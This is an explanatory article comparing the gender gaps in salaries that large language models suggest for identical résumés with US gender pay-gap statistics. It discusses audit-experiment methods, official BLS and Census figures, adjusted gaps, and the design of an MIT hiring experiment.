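# Gender gaps in the salaries language models assign, compared with the US gender pay gap

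## What the two pay gaps measure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will suggest a salary for a job candidate when asked, and the amount is often lower when the candidate is a woman. Researchers measure the difference by giving a model the same candidate more than once and changing only the signs of gender. Some then compare the result with the gender pay gap in the American workforce. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) makes this comparison for seven models from 2023 and early 2024. The largest gap was for one model in one industry, where it offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Averaged over all industries, the difference was under 3 cents. The paper compares these results with a US figure of 84 cents, taken from a White House proclamation of March 2024.

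The 84 cents compares millions of women with millions of men who do different jobs, while the other two figures compare a model's answers about the same résumés. The three numbers therefore don't show that the models are fairer than American employers. Women could earn 84 cents on the dollar even if every employer paid women and men alike for the same job. A model could produce the 97-cent figure by suggesting lower pay for every woman than for a man with the same résumé.

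### Ratios, gaps and log points

A pay ratio is women's pay divided by men's, usually given in cents per dollar. The pay gap is a dollar minus that ratio, so a ratio of 89 cents is a gap of 11 cents.

Take a model that offers a man $100,000 and a woman $89,000. Her offer is 11% below his, which is the percentage gap with men's pay as the base. His offer is 12.4% above hers, which is the same difference with women's pay as the base. Economists who estimate pay gaps by regression mostly work with natural logarithms, and their unit is the log point, one hundredth of a difference in logs. Here that comes to 100 × (ln 100,000 − ln 89,000), or about 11.7 log points. The log figure always falls between the two percentages, and for small gaps all three nearly coincide:

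| Pay ratio | Gap in cents, or % of men's pay | Gap as % of women's pay | Gap in log points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 cents | 16 | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| 89 cents | 11 | 12.4 | 11.7 |
| 97 cents | 3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

Studies of language models differ in the base they use for pay gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on 2,484 résumés, gives gaps as percentages of the average salary for the female versions. Its largest gap, 2.82%, means the female versions were assigned about 97.3 cents for every dollar assigned to the male versions. Other studies give gaps in dollars, which readers can convert to cents on the dollar only if they know the salary. A $2,400 gap is 2.4 cents on the dollar for a $100,000 job and 4.8 cents for a $50,000 job.

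People also use "gap" and "ratio" interchangeably, which misleads readers more than the choice of base does. Gerszberg and colleagues write in their introduction of "pay gaps around 89 cents", but their results section makes clear that a woman receives 89 cents for each dollar a man receives, so the gap is 11 cents. Later in the same paper they mention "pay gaps over 10 cents", using the word in its ordinary sense. In this literature, a figure in the eighties or nineties is almost certainly a ratio, even when it is called a gap.

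### Different workers, or the same résumé twice

The US figure of 84 cents reflects a raw gap. Statisticians divide the typical earnings of women who work full time by those of men who work full time, without adjusting for anything else. These women and men differ in occupation, employer and experience. Part of the raw gap therefore comes from sorting, the uneven spread of women and men across occupations, industries and employers that pay differently. A hospital that paid female and male surgeons the same, and female and male nurses the same, would still have a raw gap if most of the surgeons were men.

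Economists try to adjust for differences in occupation, industry, experience and other characteristics recorded in a survey by using a regression to estimate how pay varies with each. The pay difference that remains between women and men is the adjusted gap. Its size depends heavily on which characteristics are included. If men work longer hours and the survey doesn't record hours, the adjusted gap still includes the pay for those extra hours. If employers keep women out of better-paid occupations, adjusting for occupation removes some of the effect of that discrimination from the gap.

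An audit experiment avoids the regression. The researcher submits candidates who are identical except for a detail that signals group membership. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered help-wanted ads in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, randomly giving each an African-American- or White-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks, and because the names were assigned at random, better qualifications could not explain the difference.

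Researchers can test a language model with a crossed design, in which every résumé appears with every name. An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under fifty names, but a model has no record of earlier requests when each is sent separately. Gerszberg and colleagues put each of 120 résumés under each of 50 names, half common for men and half common for women. In a second experiment they used 25 gender-neutral names, each followed in turn by "she/her", "he/him" and "they/them". The women and men in such an experiment have the same occupations, schooling and work history, so sorting contributes nothing to the gap.

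The experiment measures the response to a gender cue, which can also convey other information. A first name can suggest race, age or social class, and "Mrs." signals marriage. Keita and colleagues labeled their female versions "Mrs." or "Ms.", and in GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the choice between the two shifted the gap by roughly $450 to $570.

### How a model arrives at a salary

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a few digits) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a vast quantity of text, then train it further to follow instructions. A salary figure such as $95,000 is a likely continuation of the text so far. The model doesn't look up a pay scale or company budget unless it searches for one.

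Searching makes a model's wage estimates much more accurate when an official figure exists. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 for the mean US wage in many occupations and told it to use an official source. Its estimates differed from the government figures by 0.1% on average. But the gender-gap studies ask for the right offer for a particular candidate, which no official source lists.

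Gerszberg and colleagues began their prompt (the text given to the model) by telling the model that it was a hiring manager filling a named role with the most qualified candidates. They then asked, "What is the total annual compensation that you offer?" and gave the candidate's name and résumé.

The role assigned in the first line of the prompt can change the salary considerably. Keita and colleagues had each model read the same résumés once as a regular recruiter under time pressure and once as a senior human-resources expert with training in fairness. The senior role raised the average salary by 3.6% in GPT-3.5, 4.8% in DeepSeek and 7.2% in Llama, lowered it by 9.4% in Mistral, and left it almost unchanged in GPT-4o-mini. In the other four models, these shifts were two to four times as large as the gap between the male and female versions. The Mistral figure is the least certain, since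 over two fifths of that model's usable salary answers in the senior role came from a supplementary run on local machines. Comparing dollar figures from different studies therefore means little. The difference between women and men under the same prompt is more meaningful, though it too can change with the role.

Even an identical prompt can produce different amounts, because the software usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, then at temperature T the probability of that token is

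pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose each salary is a single token and a model at temperature 1 is twice as likely to write $90,000 as $95,000. At temperature 0.5 it is four times as likely, and as the temperature approaches 0 it writes the most probable figure almost every time. Gerszberg and colleagues used a temperature of 1. Keita and colleagues used 0.5 for four models and 0 for Mistral, and they caution that even 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which of two almost equally likely figures the model writes.

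If a model offers Emily $90,000 and Jacob $95,000, that one pair of answers is weak evidence of anything. Researchers need many answers, and the gap they report is a difference between two distributions. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) sent each of 7,600 distinct prompts 13 times to each of four versions of ChatGPT. For one version, GPT-4 Turbo, the median recommendation to an employee was the same whether the employee's pronouns were "he" or "she", but the mean was $1,324 higher for "he" because the model gave the various amounts in different proportions.

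Researchers also use different rules to turn a model's replies into numbers. Geiger and colleagues averaged the amounts when a model gave a range, and they dropped replies without a dollar value. Gerszberg and colleagues repeated a question until they got an answer they could read. Refusals were rare enough in the newer ChatGPT versions to make little difference, but the oldest version gave no figure for almost 3% of the employee's requests.

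### Offers, advice and invented workers

Researchers have set models three kinds of salary task, and a gap means something different in each.

In one, the model sets an offer on behalf of an employer, as in the hiring-manager prompt above. A lower figure for a woman would cost her money directly if the employer followed it. Few employers seem to work this way yet. In a February 2026 survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, covered by the trade publication HR Dive, 57% of human-resources and pay professionals had not begun to experiment with AI in pay and benefits. Jamie Eisner, a lawyer at the firm Offit Kurman, told HR Dive that employers generally do not have language models assign dollar figures to a role or a worker, and that AI more often shapes the data and assumptions that go into the decision. Korn Ferry's *Global Total Rewards Pulse Survey* (2026), with answers from 5,512 organizations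 in June, likewise found most of them at an early stage with AI. That may change, since about 40% of the leaders surveyed for Korn Ferry's undated article *Will AI Ever Determine Pay?* expected to use AI to determine base salaries and other pay. For now the offer task is mainly a way to test the models, and Gerszberg and colleagues treat the hiring scenario as secondary to their method.

In another task, the model advises a candidate on what salary to ask for. Geiger and colleagues wrote a prompt from a recent graduate whom Google is about to hire, who gives a degree, a university and pronouns and asks for an opening figure for the negotiation. They also wrote a version from the hiring manager. The median figure was $7,500 to $25,000 higher for the employee, depending on the version of ChatGPT, which makes sense because an opening demand depends on how hard to bargain as well as on what the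 job pays. A lower figure for a woman might therefore come from a lower estimate of her market pay or from an expectation that employers will punish a woman who asks for more, and the figure alone doesn't show which. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) gave the advice task to four newer models in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*. They add that a candidate never sees what the model would have told an otherwise identical man. An employer, by contrast, usually has the data to compare the terms it offers.

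Workers do use models for this, far more than employers use them to set pay. In January and February 2026, US users of ChatGPT sent nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings, according to OpenAI. Of these, 26.3% asked for a calculation, such as turning an hourly wage into a yearly salary, and 18.4% concerned running a business, so not all were requests for advice. Another 18.5% asked about a specific role, and 11% about a specific role at a named company. In a Harris Poll of 2,131 US adults, reported by HR Dive, one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate. The poll was for Ruth AI, which sells AI career advice and has an interest in a high number. A report covered by Fortune (2025) gave a lower figure, with 18% of employees getting salary information from AI assistants, though the question was narrower and fewer people used AI assistants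 that year. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 6% of a large sample of conversations with Claude as requests for personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers. That is about 1.5% of the sample, and only some of those conversations would have been about pay.

In the remaining task, the model invents the worker. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four models to generate a profile of a worker in each of 41 US occupations, with a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and short biography. They left the temperature at its default and collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of the models and 1,000 from the fourth. Designers and product teams use invented people like these to stand in for customers, and writers use them as characters, so nobody's pay depends on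 the salary field. Unlike in an audit experiment, the researchers name the occupation but the model picks the gender, and it can make nearly all the workers in one occupation women and nearly all those in another men. The average salary gap between the invented women and men then reflects this sorting as well as any difference in pay within occupations, much as the raw US gap does.

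## US pay gaps by occupation and industry

The two best-known US gender pay ratios moved in opposite directions in 2025. The Census Bureau compares what women and men earn over a whole year. By that measure, women earned nearly 84 cents for each dollar men earned in 2025, up from less than 81 cents in 2024, according to *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber, 2026), an Associated Press article on the Bureau's *Income in the United States* (2026). Women's pay rose 3.2% that year, while men's fell slightly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compares pay in a usual week. Women's weekly median in 2025 was $1,089, or 82.1% of men's $1,326, according to the annual edition of the BLS's *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The ratio was 82.7% in 2024.

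### Annual and weekly pay

Both ratios compare women's median earnings with men's. Both use data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly Census Bureau survey of about 60,000 households. They differ in which workers and which pay they count.

The annual ratio covers people who worked full time and year-round, meaning at least 35 hours a week for at least 50 weeks. It counts all their earnings from work in the calendar year, including bonuses, second jobs and self-employment. The weekly ratio covers people who usually work at least 35 hours a week at their main job, even if they work only eight months of the year. It excludes the self-employed, including those with incorporated businesses. Weekly earnings include overtime, commissions and tips if the worker usually receives them, according to the technical note to the third-quarter edition of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual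 Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). When interviewers have to define "usual", they say it means more than half the weeks of the past four or five months.

A bonus that arrives once a year therefore tends to drop out of the weekly figure. A banker with a salary of $150,000 and a December bonus of $100,000 earns about $2,900 in a usual week, but $250,000 in the year. If men get more of their pay in this form, the annual gap will be wider than the weekly one, and in 2023 and 2024 it was:

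| Year of earnings | Annual pay, full-time and year-round | Weekly pay, full-time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 84 cents | 83.0 cents |
| 2023 | 82.7 cents | 83.6 cents |
| 2024 | 80.9 cents | 82.7 cents |
| 2025 | nearly 84 cents | 82.1 cents |

(The weekly figure for 2022 is an average over that year's four seasonally adjusted quarters.)

Bonuses can't easily explain 2025, when the annual ratio rose by about three cents and the weekly one fell slightly. The government shutdown stopped the collection of October's data, so the weekly average for 2025 covers only eleven months, but sampling error probably matters more. Only a quarter of the monthly sample answers the earnings questions, and the weekly ratio can move a lot in a short time. The seasonally adjusted ratio rose from 80.4% in the first quarter of 2026 to 82.3% in the second and 83.5% in the third, and employers are unlikely to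 have changed how they pay women that much in six months. (The unadjusted third-quarter ratio was 83.4%, from medians of $1,127 and $1,352.)

Official figures differ even for the same year and the same definition of full-time work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Equal Pay Day* (2026) gives a ratio of 83% for full-time, year-round workers in 2024, about two percentage points above the 80.9% in the table. The 83% comes from the American Community Survey, a much larger survey than the one used for the table. The ratio changes more when part-time and part-year workers are included. The Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) puts it at 75.6% for everyone with earnings in 2024. The unadjusted gap for 2024 is therefore between 17 and 24 cents on the dollar, depending on the survey and the workers included.

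Medians also don't show the pay gap among the highest earners. Among full-time workers with advanced degrees in the third quarter of 2026, the best-paid tenth of men earned at least $4,985 a week and the best-paid tenth of women at least $3,572, or 72% of the men's figure.

### The source of the 84 cents

The 84-cent figure that Gerszberg and colleagues compare with the salaries their models assigned comes from the White House's *A Proclamation on National Equal Pay Day, 2024* (2024). In it, President Biden wrote that women with full-time, year-round jobs get "an average of 84 cents" for each dollar that men get, but he gave no source or year. His description matches the Census Bureau's annual ratio, except that the ratio compares medians rather than averages. Michigan Public (2024), a radio network, attributed the same number to the Census Bureau that week and added that it had been 83.7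 cents the year before.

The 84 cents in the proclamation that Gerszberg and colleagues cite describes pay in 2022. IWPR (2025) gives the same figure for that year, and the timing is consistent. The Census Bureau publishes each year's ratio the following September and Equal Pay Day falls in March, so the newest ratio on any Equal Pay Day is about two years old. The White House's *A Proclamation on National Equal Pay Day, 2022* (2022), for example, gives 83 cents for 2020. *Proclamation 10530—National Equal Pay Day, 2023* (Biden, 2023), issued a year before the proclamation they cite, also gives 84 cents, presumably rounded up from 83.7 cents for 2021.

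The ratio then fell two years in a row, to 82.7% in 2023 and 80.9% in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income in the United States* for 2024. In 2024, men's median earnings rose 3.7% while women's did not change significantly. The 2023 fall was the first statistically significant one since 2003, according to the National Women's Law Center's *How big is the gender wage gap now?*, and IWPR called the 2024 fall the biggest since 1966. In 2025 the ratio recovered to almost exactly what it was when the White House quoted it. Replacing the old 84 cents with the current figure would therefore barely change the comparison with the models, though using the 2024 figure would have widened the human gap by three cents.

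*The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023) gives another 84% figure, the ratio of women's to men's median hourly earnings in 2020. Hourly pay adjusts for differences in hours among full-time workers, which both official ratios leave in. Two people who work 36 and 50 hours a week both count as full-time, but the second will usually earn more per week at the same hourly rate.

### Gaps within occupations

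A national ratio mixes all jobs together. The BLS also publishes medians for women and men in each major occupational group. These are the figures for full-time workers in the third quarter of 2026, in order of the ratio:

| Occupational group | Women's weekly median | Men's weekly median | Pay ratio | Women in the group (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | $963 | $1,325 | 72.7 cents | 4.0 |
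| Installation, maintenance and repair | $917 | $1,261 | 72.7 cents | 0.2 |
| Construction and extraction | $863 | $1,178 | 73.3 cents | 0.2 |
| Professional | $1,450 | $1,888 | 76.8 cents | 18.0 |
| Management, business and finance | $1,576 | $1,986 | 79.4 cents | 11.7 |
| Production, transportation and material moving | $825 | $1,023 | 80.6 cents | 3.7 |
| Service | $760 | $876 | 86.8 cents | 8.6 |
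| Farming, fishing and forestry | $695 | $764 | 91.0 cents | 0.2 |
| Office and administrative support | $989 | $1,079 | 91.7 cents | 8.7 |

The ratio is lower in six of the nine groups than in the workforce as a whole, where it was 83.4 cents on the dollar. This is because 54% of women who work full time are in managerial and professional jobs, the best-paid ones, compared with 40% of men. That difference narrows the national gap, though one might expect sorting to widen it. In a rough calculation that averages women's and men's medians across the five broadest groups, weighted by how many of each work there, women earn about 86% of what men do. If women kept their own medians but were spread over those groups as men are, they would earn about 79%.

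So the sorting of women and men across very broad occupational groups works in women's favor, though the sorting within those groups largely accounts for what works against them. The "professional" group includes teachers and social workers as well as surgeons and software engineers, so its pay ratio compares women and men with quite different jobs.

Pay ratios for small groups also need caution because they can change sharply from year to year. In the third quarter of 2025, median earnings in construction and extraction were $1,272 for women and $1,110 for men, so women appeared to earn 115 cents for every dollar men earned. A year later the ratio was 73 cents. Only about 230,000 women work full-time in this group, or 0.19% of the full-time workforce. The survey collects earnings data from roughly 45,000 households a quarter. If each had one full-time worker, about 85 of those workers would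 be women in this group, so a few well-paid women in one quarter's sample could produce the reversal.

The gap mostly persists within detailed occupations, which give a closer comparison. IWPR's *The Numbers Don't Add Up* (2026) uses the BLS figures for 2025, again averaged over eleven months. Women earned less than men in all 20 of the occupations that employ the most women and all 20 that employ the most men. Among occupations with enough data, women earned between 70 and 90 cents for every dollar men earned in nearly two thirds, and at least 5% less than men in over four fifths. The largest gap was $846 a week.

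Women who manage medical and health services had median earnings of $1,539 a week, compared with $1,992 for men, or 77% as much. The gap is wider among secretaries and administrative assistants. IWPR reported that women hold more than 91% of those jobs but earned 72.4 cents for every dollar men earned. Because so few men do this work, their median is less certain than the women's. Among broader occupational categories, legal occupations had the largest gap in 2025, according to USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap*.

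Women and men with the same job title may do different work. Minot and colleagues compared the wording of women's and men's résumés within detailed occupations, using a database of over 200 million US résumés and inferring each worker's gender. Female lawyers more often used words from family law, such as "guardianship", while male lawyers more often used words from intellectual property and personal injury. Among software developers, men more often mentioned "embedded" and "hardware", and women more often mentioned "requirements" and "tests", which suggests that women more often worked in quality assurance.

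The same study gives a reason to doubt that specialties like these explain the gaps within occupations. Minot and colleagues compared the differences in résumé wording with BLS earnings from 2005 to 2017 and found that women's relative pay was higher in occupations where the résumés differed more. Registered nurses, for example, had large differences in wording and a small pay gap, while general managers had small differences and a large gap. The correlation was modest (r = 0.34), but it held after controlling for year, type of occupation and the share of women in the job. Specialization may well lower women's pay in law and software, but across occupations it has no simple association with larger gaps.

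### Industries and employers

An occupation is the kind of work someone does, and an industry is what the employer produces or sells. An accountant at a hospital has a financial occupation in the health care industry. Industry averages therefore combine many occupations.

The quarterly BLS release does not break pay down by industry, but the American Community Survey records each worker's industry. Bach, Chernozhukov and Spindler (2018), in *Closing the U.S. Gender Wage Gap Requires Understanding Its Heterogeneity*, used the 2016 survey to estimate how the gap differs between 14 industries for workers with otherwise similar recorded characteristics. They found relatively large gaps in finance, insurance and real estate, and in professional and related services. This held both for workers with a bachelor's degree and for those with no more than a high school diploma, though industry generally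 made more difference for the less educated workers. These estimates hold occupation and education constant, so they are not raw ratios of women's to men's median pay in each industry.

Household surveys rarely identify the employer, so separating pay differences between firms from those within firms requires linking surveys to employers' records. *The Expanding Gender Earnings Gap* (Goldin, Kerr, Olivetti and Barth, 2017) links the 2000 census to earnings that employers reported. Among college graduates, the gap grew by 34 log points between the ages of 26 and 39. About 44% of the growth came from men moving more often into better-paying positions, industries and firms, and the other 56% came from men's pay rising faster than women's within firms. The data are old, but they show why a single ratio can't describe everyone in an industry. For example, a bank's gap may be small among new graduates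 even if it is large among people in their late thirties.

The weekly BLS figures have the same pattern by age. In the third quarter of 2026, women aged 16 to 24 earned 88.6% as much as men of that age, and women aged 55 and over earned 78.1% as much. The two age groups are from different generations, so the difference between their pay gaps isn't purely an effect of growing older.

### What regressions leave unexplained

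Blau and Kahn's *The Gender Wage Gap* (2017) is the standard attempt to measure how much of the US gap different factors account for. It uses the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed the same families since 1968 and so records each person's actual years of work. In 2010, women working full time earned 79.3% as much per hour as men. Holding education, experience, region and race constant raised the estimated ratio to 82.1%, and also holding occupation, industry and union membership constant raised it to 91.6%.

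The raw gap was about 21 cents on the dollar, and the adjusted gap was about 8 cents. On a log scale, differences in occupation accounted for about 33% of the raw gap and differences in industry for about 18%, while about 38% remained unexplained. The women in the sample had more schooling than the men, so based on education alone, they would have been expected to earn more.

Adjusted gaps can differ by a factor of two between studies solely because the studies use different controls. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that women earned 18.6% less than men in 2025 after controls for race and ethnicity, education, age, marital status and state. It does not list occupation or industry among the controls, and the result is about as large as the raw weekly gap. The institute's *The gender pay gap widened slightly in 2025* reports that women with advanced degrees earned an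 average of $49.67 an hour, less than the $50.61 average for men with only a college degree.

Much of the pay gap exists within occupations, as the figures for secretaries and health managers suggest. Goldin's *A Grand Gender Convergence* (2014) concludes that most of it does, so giving women the same mix of occupations as men would remove less than half of it. Her explanation is that in corporate, financial and legal jobs, pay rises more than in proportion to the hours worked. For example, a lawyer who works 60 hours a week and answers clients at night might earn $240,000, while a colleague who works 40 predictable hours earns $120,000. The first works 50% more hours and earns twice as much. If women do more of the care at home and so take the predictable schedule more often, their average hourly pay will be lower even if the firm applies one pay scale to everybody.

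Goldin's counterexample is pharmacy, where workers can easily take over each other's customers, so pay is close to proportional to hours and the gender gap is small. Employers in other fields could narrow their gaps by making their workers better substitutes for one another. Bach and colleagues found some support for the role of hours. The gap increased with working hours among people with a high school diploma or less, rather than among graduates, where one would look first based on Goldin's theory.

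All these figures are averages over women, and Bach and colleagues argue that the average describes few of them. Their sample was 642,229 people aged 25 to 65 who worked full time and year-round. A conventional analysis gave adjusted gaps of 17% for the less educated group and 14% for graduates. That approach gives every woman in a group the same gap. They replaced it with a regression in which the gap depends on her characteristics. In simplified form:

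ln(payᵢ) = controlsᵢ + Fᵢ × (β₀ + β₁z₁ᵢ + β₂z₂ᵢ + …) + errorᵢ

Here Fᵢ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and each z is a characteristic such as being married or working in finance. The expression in brackets is the estimated gap for a woman with those characteristics. With every pair of characteristics included, the regression for graduates had 4,382 variables, too many to estimate reliably with ordinary methods. Bach and colleagues therefore used the lasso, a method that shrinks coefficients and sets many of them to zero. Their version is designed to avoid dropping variables that matter for the gap.

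Among graduates, the median of the estimated gaps was around 9%, and 4% of the women earned significantly more than comparable men. Among women with a high school diploma or less, half had a gap of at least 21%. The gap was statistically significant for 90% of the less educated women and 40% of the graduates. (The remaining 60% of graduates did not necessarily have equal pay. An estimate for such a specific type of person is imprecise, and a real gap can fail the test.)

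Marriage made the most difference to the gap, which was 9 to 12 percentage points larger for a married woman living with her spouse than for a woman who had never married. Having children at home added about 5 points, so a married mother's gap could be about 15 points larger than that of a never-married woman without children in the same occupation and industry. The gap was smaller for women of other races than for White women. Raw weekly earnings for 2026 also show a smaller gap for Black women, who earned 95.6% as much as Black men, while White women earned 81.6% as much as White men. Black women's ratio is higher partly because Black men earn so little, and Black women still earned only 71 cents for every dollar White men earned.

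### Whether the adjusted gap measures discrimination

Employer discrimination and other factors can both contribute to the adjusted gap and to the rest of the pay gap, so the adjusted gap does not measure how much of the pay gap discrimination causes.

Suppose a hypothetical firm has 100 women and 100 men who are equally qualified. It pays every manager $100,000 and every clerk $50,000, but it promotes 50 of the men and only 25 of the women to manager because its directors prefer male managers. The men earn $75,000 on average and the women $62,500, or about 83 cents for every dollar the men earn. Discrimination caused this entire raw gap, but the adjusted gap in a regression that controls for job is zero, because men and women in the same job earn the same.

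Controlling for occupation can also hide the underpayment of whole fields. Minot and colleagues mention the systemic devaluation of female-dominated fields as one possible explanation for the remaining gap. But if employers pay care workers badly because most of them are women, a regression that controls for occupation compares female care workers with male care workers, who earn the same low wage. The regression therefore counts the effect as part of the gap explained by occupation.

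Errors in the other direction come from what the survey doesn't measure. Bach and colleagues describe their estimates as a penalty relative to "otherwise identical men", but the men are identical only in the characteristics that the American Community Survey records. Unlike the panel that Blau and Kahn used, the survey doesn't record work history, so a woman who spent six years at home with children may look as experienced as a man who never stopped working. That could account for some of the extra gap among mothers. The controls also divide occupations into only 26 groups. Groups this broad can put surgeons and nurses together, and some of the remaining gap is then due to men and women working in different occupations within the same group.

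Unmeasured differences can also hide discrimination. If the firm in the example demands more of women before it promotes them, its female managers will tend to be better at the job than its male managers. Equal salaries would then underpay the women for their ability, and a regression that doesn't control for ability would miss this. So the adjusted gap is neither an upper nor a lower limit on discrimination. Adding a control doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate, because the control may reflect how employers treated the worker rather than what she brought to the job.

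That line is hard to draw for working hours. In Goldin's account, a firm may reward long hours while treating women the same as men who work the same schedule. The White House's 2024 proclamation still lists the care that "disproportionately" falls on women, along with barriers to good jobs, among the causes of an unfair gap. It makes sense to hold hours constant when asking only whether an employer pays women and men equally for the same work, but not when asking whether women have an equal chance to earn, because the difference in hours is then part of the objection. Better data could show how much of the gap is associated with long hours, but not which of these questions a measure of the gap should address.

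## Pay offers for identical résumés in the MIT hiring experiment

Surveys never record every difference between women's and men's careers, so people can always dispute what an adjusted pay gap means. Nina Gerszberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving language models the same résumés under different names. The work began as Gerszberg's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2024, advised by the economist Andrew Lo, and the paper followed in 2026. Most of the seven models offered women less than men with the same résumé, but most also tended to rate the women as more qualified and to hire them more often.

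### Résumés, names and questions

The résumés came from a public collection on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. The collection covers 24 fields, including aviation, banking, teaching, construction and cooking. Keita and colleagues later used all 2,484 of its résumés. The uploader describes them as examples from a commercial résumé-building site, so Keita and colleagues treat them as stand-ins for real applications. Nearly all of them replace employers' names with "Company Name", so a model can't base its offer on where the candidate has worked.

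Gerszberg and colleagues used five résumés from each field, 120 in all. They converted the files to plain text, repaired the formatting by hand and removed identifying details that the uploader had missed. They then scored how closely each repaired text matched the original in meaning and kept the five closest matches in each field, all at least 97% similar. The résumés that convert most accurately aren't necessarily typical of their fields.

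The 25 names for each gender were common among American children born in the 2000s, such as Jacob and Tyler for men and Emily and Kayla for women. Gender-neutral names, such as Jordan, Casey and Riley, allow a cleaner comparison, because Jordan with "she/her" and Jordan with "he/him" differ only in the pronoun. Some neutral names are more common for one sex, since the selection rule allowed up to three quarters of the people with a name to be of the same sex. This doesn't favor either gender in the results, because each neutral name appears with every pronoun.

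For each combination of résumé and name, the models answered three questions in separate prompts: whether to hire the candidate, how qualified the candidate was, and what total annual compensation to offer. The pay question doesn't specify whether to include bonuses and benefits, which probably makes the answers more variable.

The experiment used four versions of the prompt. The first contained only the hiring-manager instruction, the question and the résumé. The second also asked for reasons, the third instead added a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, and the fourth added both. *On Bias in Large Language Models*, a poster by Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, describes the statement as a request to be "as fair and equitable as possible" and to consider those three values.

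The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters). For GPT-4, the paper's tables of statistical tests cover only the pronouns. Each model made 3,000 pay offers per gender (120 résumés × 25 names) for each version of the prompt and set of names.

### From dollars to standardized offers

Gerszberg and colleagues put every pay offer on a common scale before pooling them, because pay varies much more between fields than between women and men with the same résumé. Pooling the raw dollar amounts would not have biased the average, since every résumé appears equally often with each gender, but the spread between jobs such as chef and engineer would have made a gap of a few percent harder to detect.

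They began by averaging all the offers for a résumé r, whatever the candidate's gender, to get A_r. They then calculated the standard deviation of the offers separately for each gender, σ_g, and combined these into one typical spread for the résumé:

σ_r = √(Σ σ_g² / n)

Here n is the number of gender groups, which is two for the gendered names and three for the pronouns. Finally, they converted each offer C into a standardized offer:

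C_standard = (C − A_r) / σ_r

Suppose the offers for a chef's résumé average $60,000 with a spread of $5,000. An offer of $58,000 is 0.4 spreads below the average, so it becomes −0.4. If the offers for an engineer's résumé average $120,000 with a spread of $10,000, an offer of $116,000 also becomes −0.4. The researchers can then pool the offers for both résumés. Measuring the spread within each gender, rather than across all the offers, also prevents a large gap between women and men from widening the spread and making the gap look smaller.

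Because the standardized scale has no dollars in it, the paper's main pay chart doesn't show the size of the pay gap in dollars. It shows the difference between the share of women's offers that are above the average and the share of men's. If 45% of women's offers and 55% of men's are above the average, the difference is 10 percentage points, but the pay gap depends on how far apart the offers are. With those shares, a model that always answers either $99,000 or $101,000 would have a gap of 0.2 cents on the dollar, while a model that always answers either $80,000 or $120,000 would have a gap of about 4 cents. So the model with the longest bar does not necessarily have the largest pay gap.

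### How much the offers differed

Gerszberg and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether women's and men's offers differed. At every pay level, the test compares the share of women's offers below that level with the share of men's. The largest difference between the two shares is D. The p-value is the probability of a D at least as large as the one observed if gender made no difference to the offers.

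The paper's appendix lists p-values, which are hard to interpret as sizes, but it is possible to recover D from them. With n offers per gender, and unless D is very small,

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²), so D ≈ √(ln(2/p) / n).

For GPT-3.5 with pronouns and the plain prompt, p was 0.00044. With n = 3,000, D is 0.053, or 5.3 percentage points. The same calculation for all the models gives these differences between women's and men's offers, in percentage points:

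| Model | Gendered names, plain prompt | Pronouns, plain prompt | Pronouns, with reasons | Pronouns, with diversity statement | Pronouns, with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
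| GPT-4 | – | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Differences above about 3.5 points are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2 points, so the smallest numbers in the table are not evidence of a difference.

With pronouns and the plain prompt, five of the seven models offered women and men significantly different pay. The other two, GPT-4 and Gemini, are also the exceptions to the paper's finding that models offer women less. With gendered names, only the Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters showed significant differences. In all six models with results for both, the difference was larger with pronouns than with names, perhaps because a pronoun states the gender outright.

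The appendix reports 52 tests comparing women's pay with men's, across both sets of names and all four prompts. Of these, 29 are significant, while chance would produce about three. But 16 of the 29 come from those same two Llama models, so the evidence for the claim about "most models" is much weaker for some models than for others.

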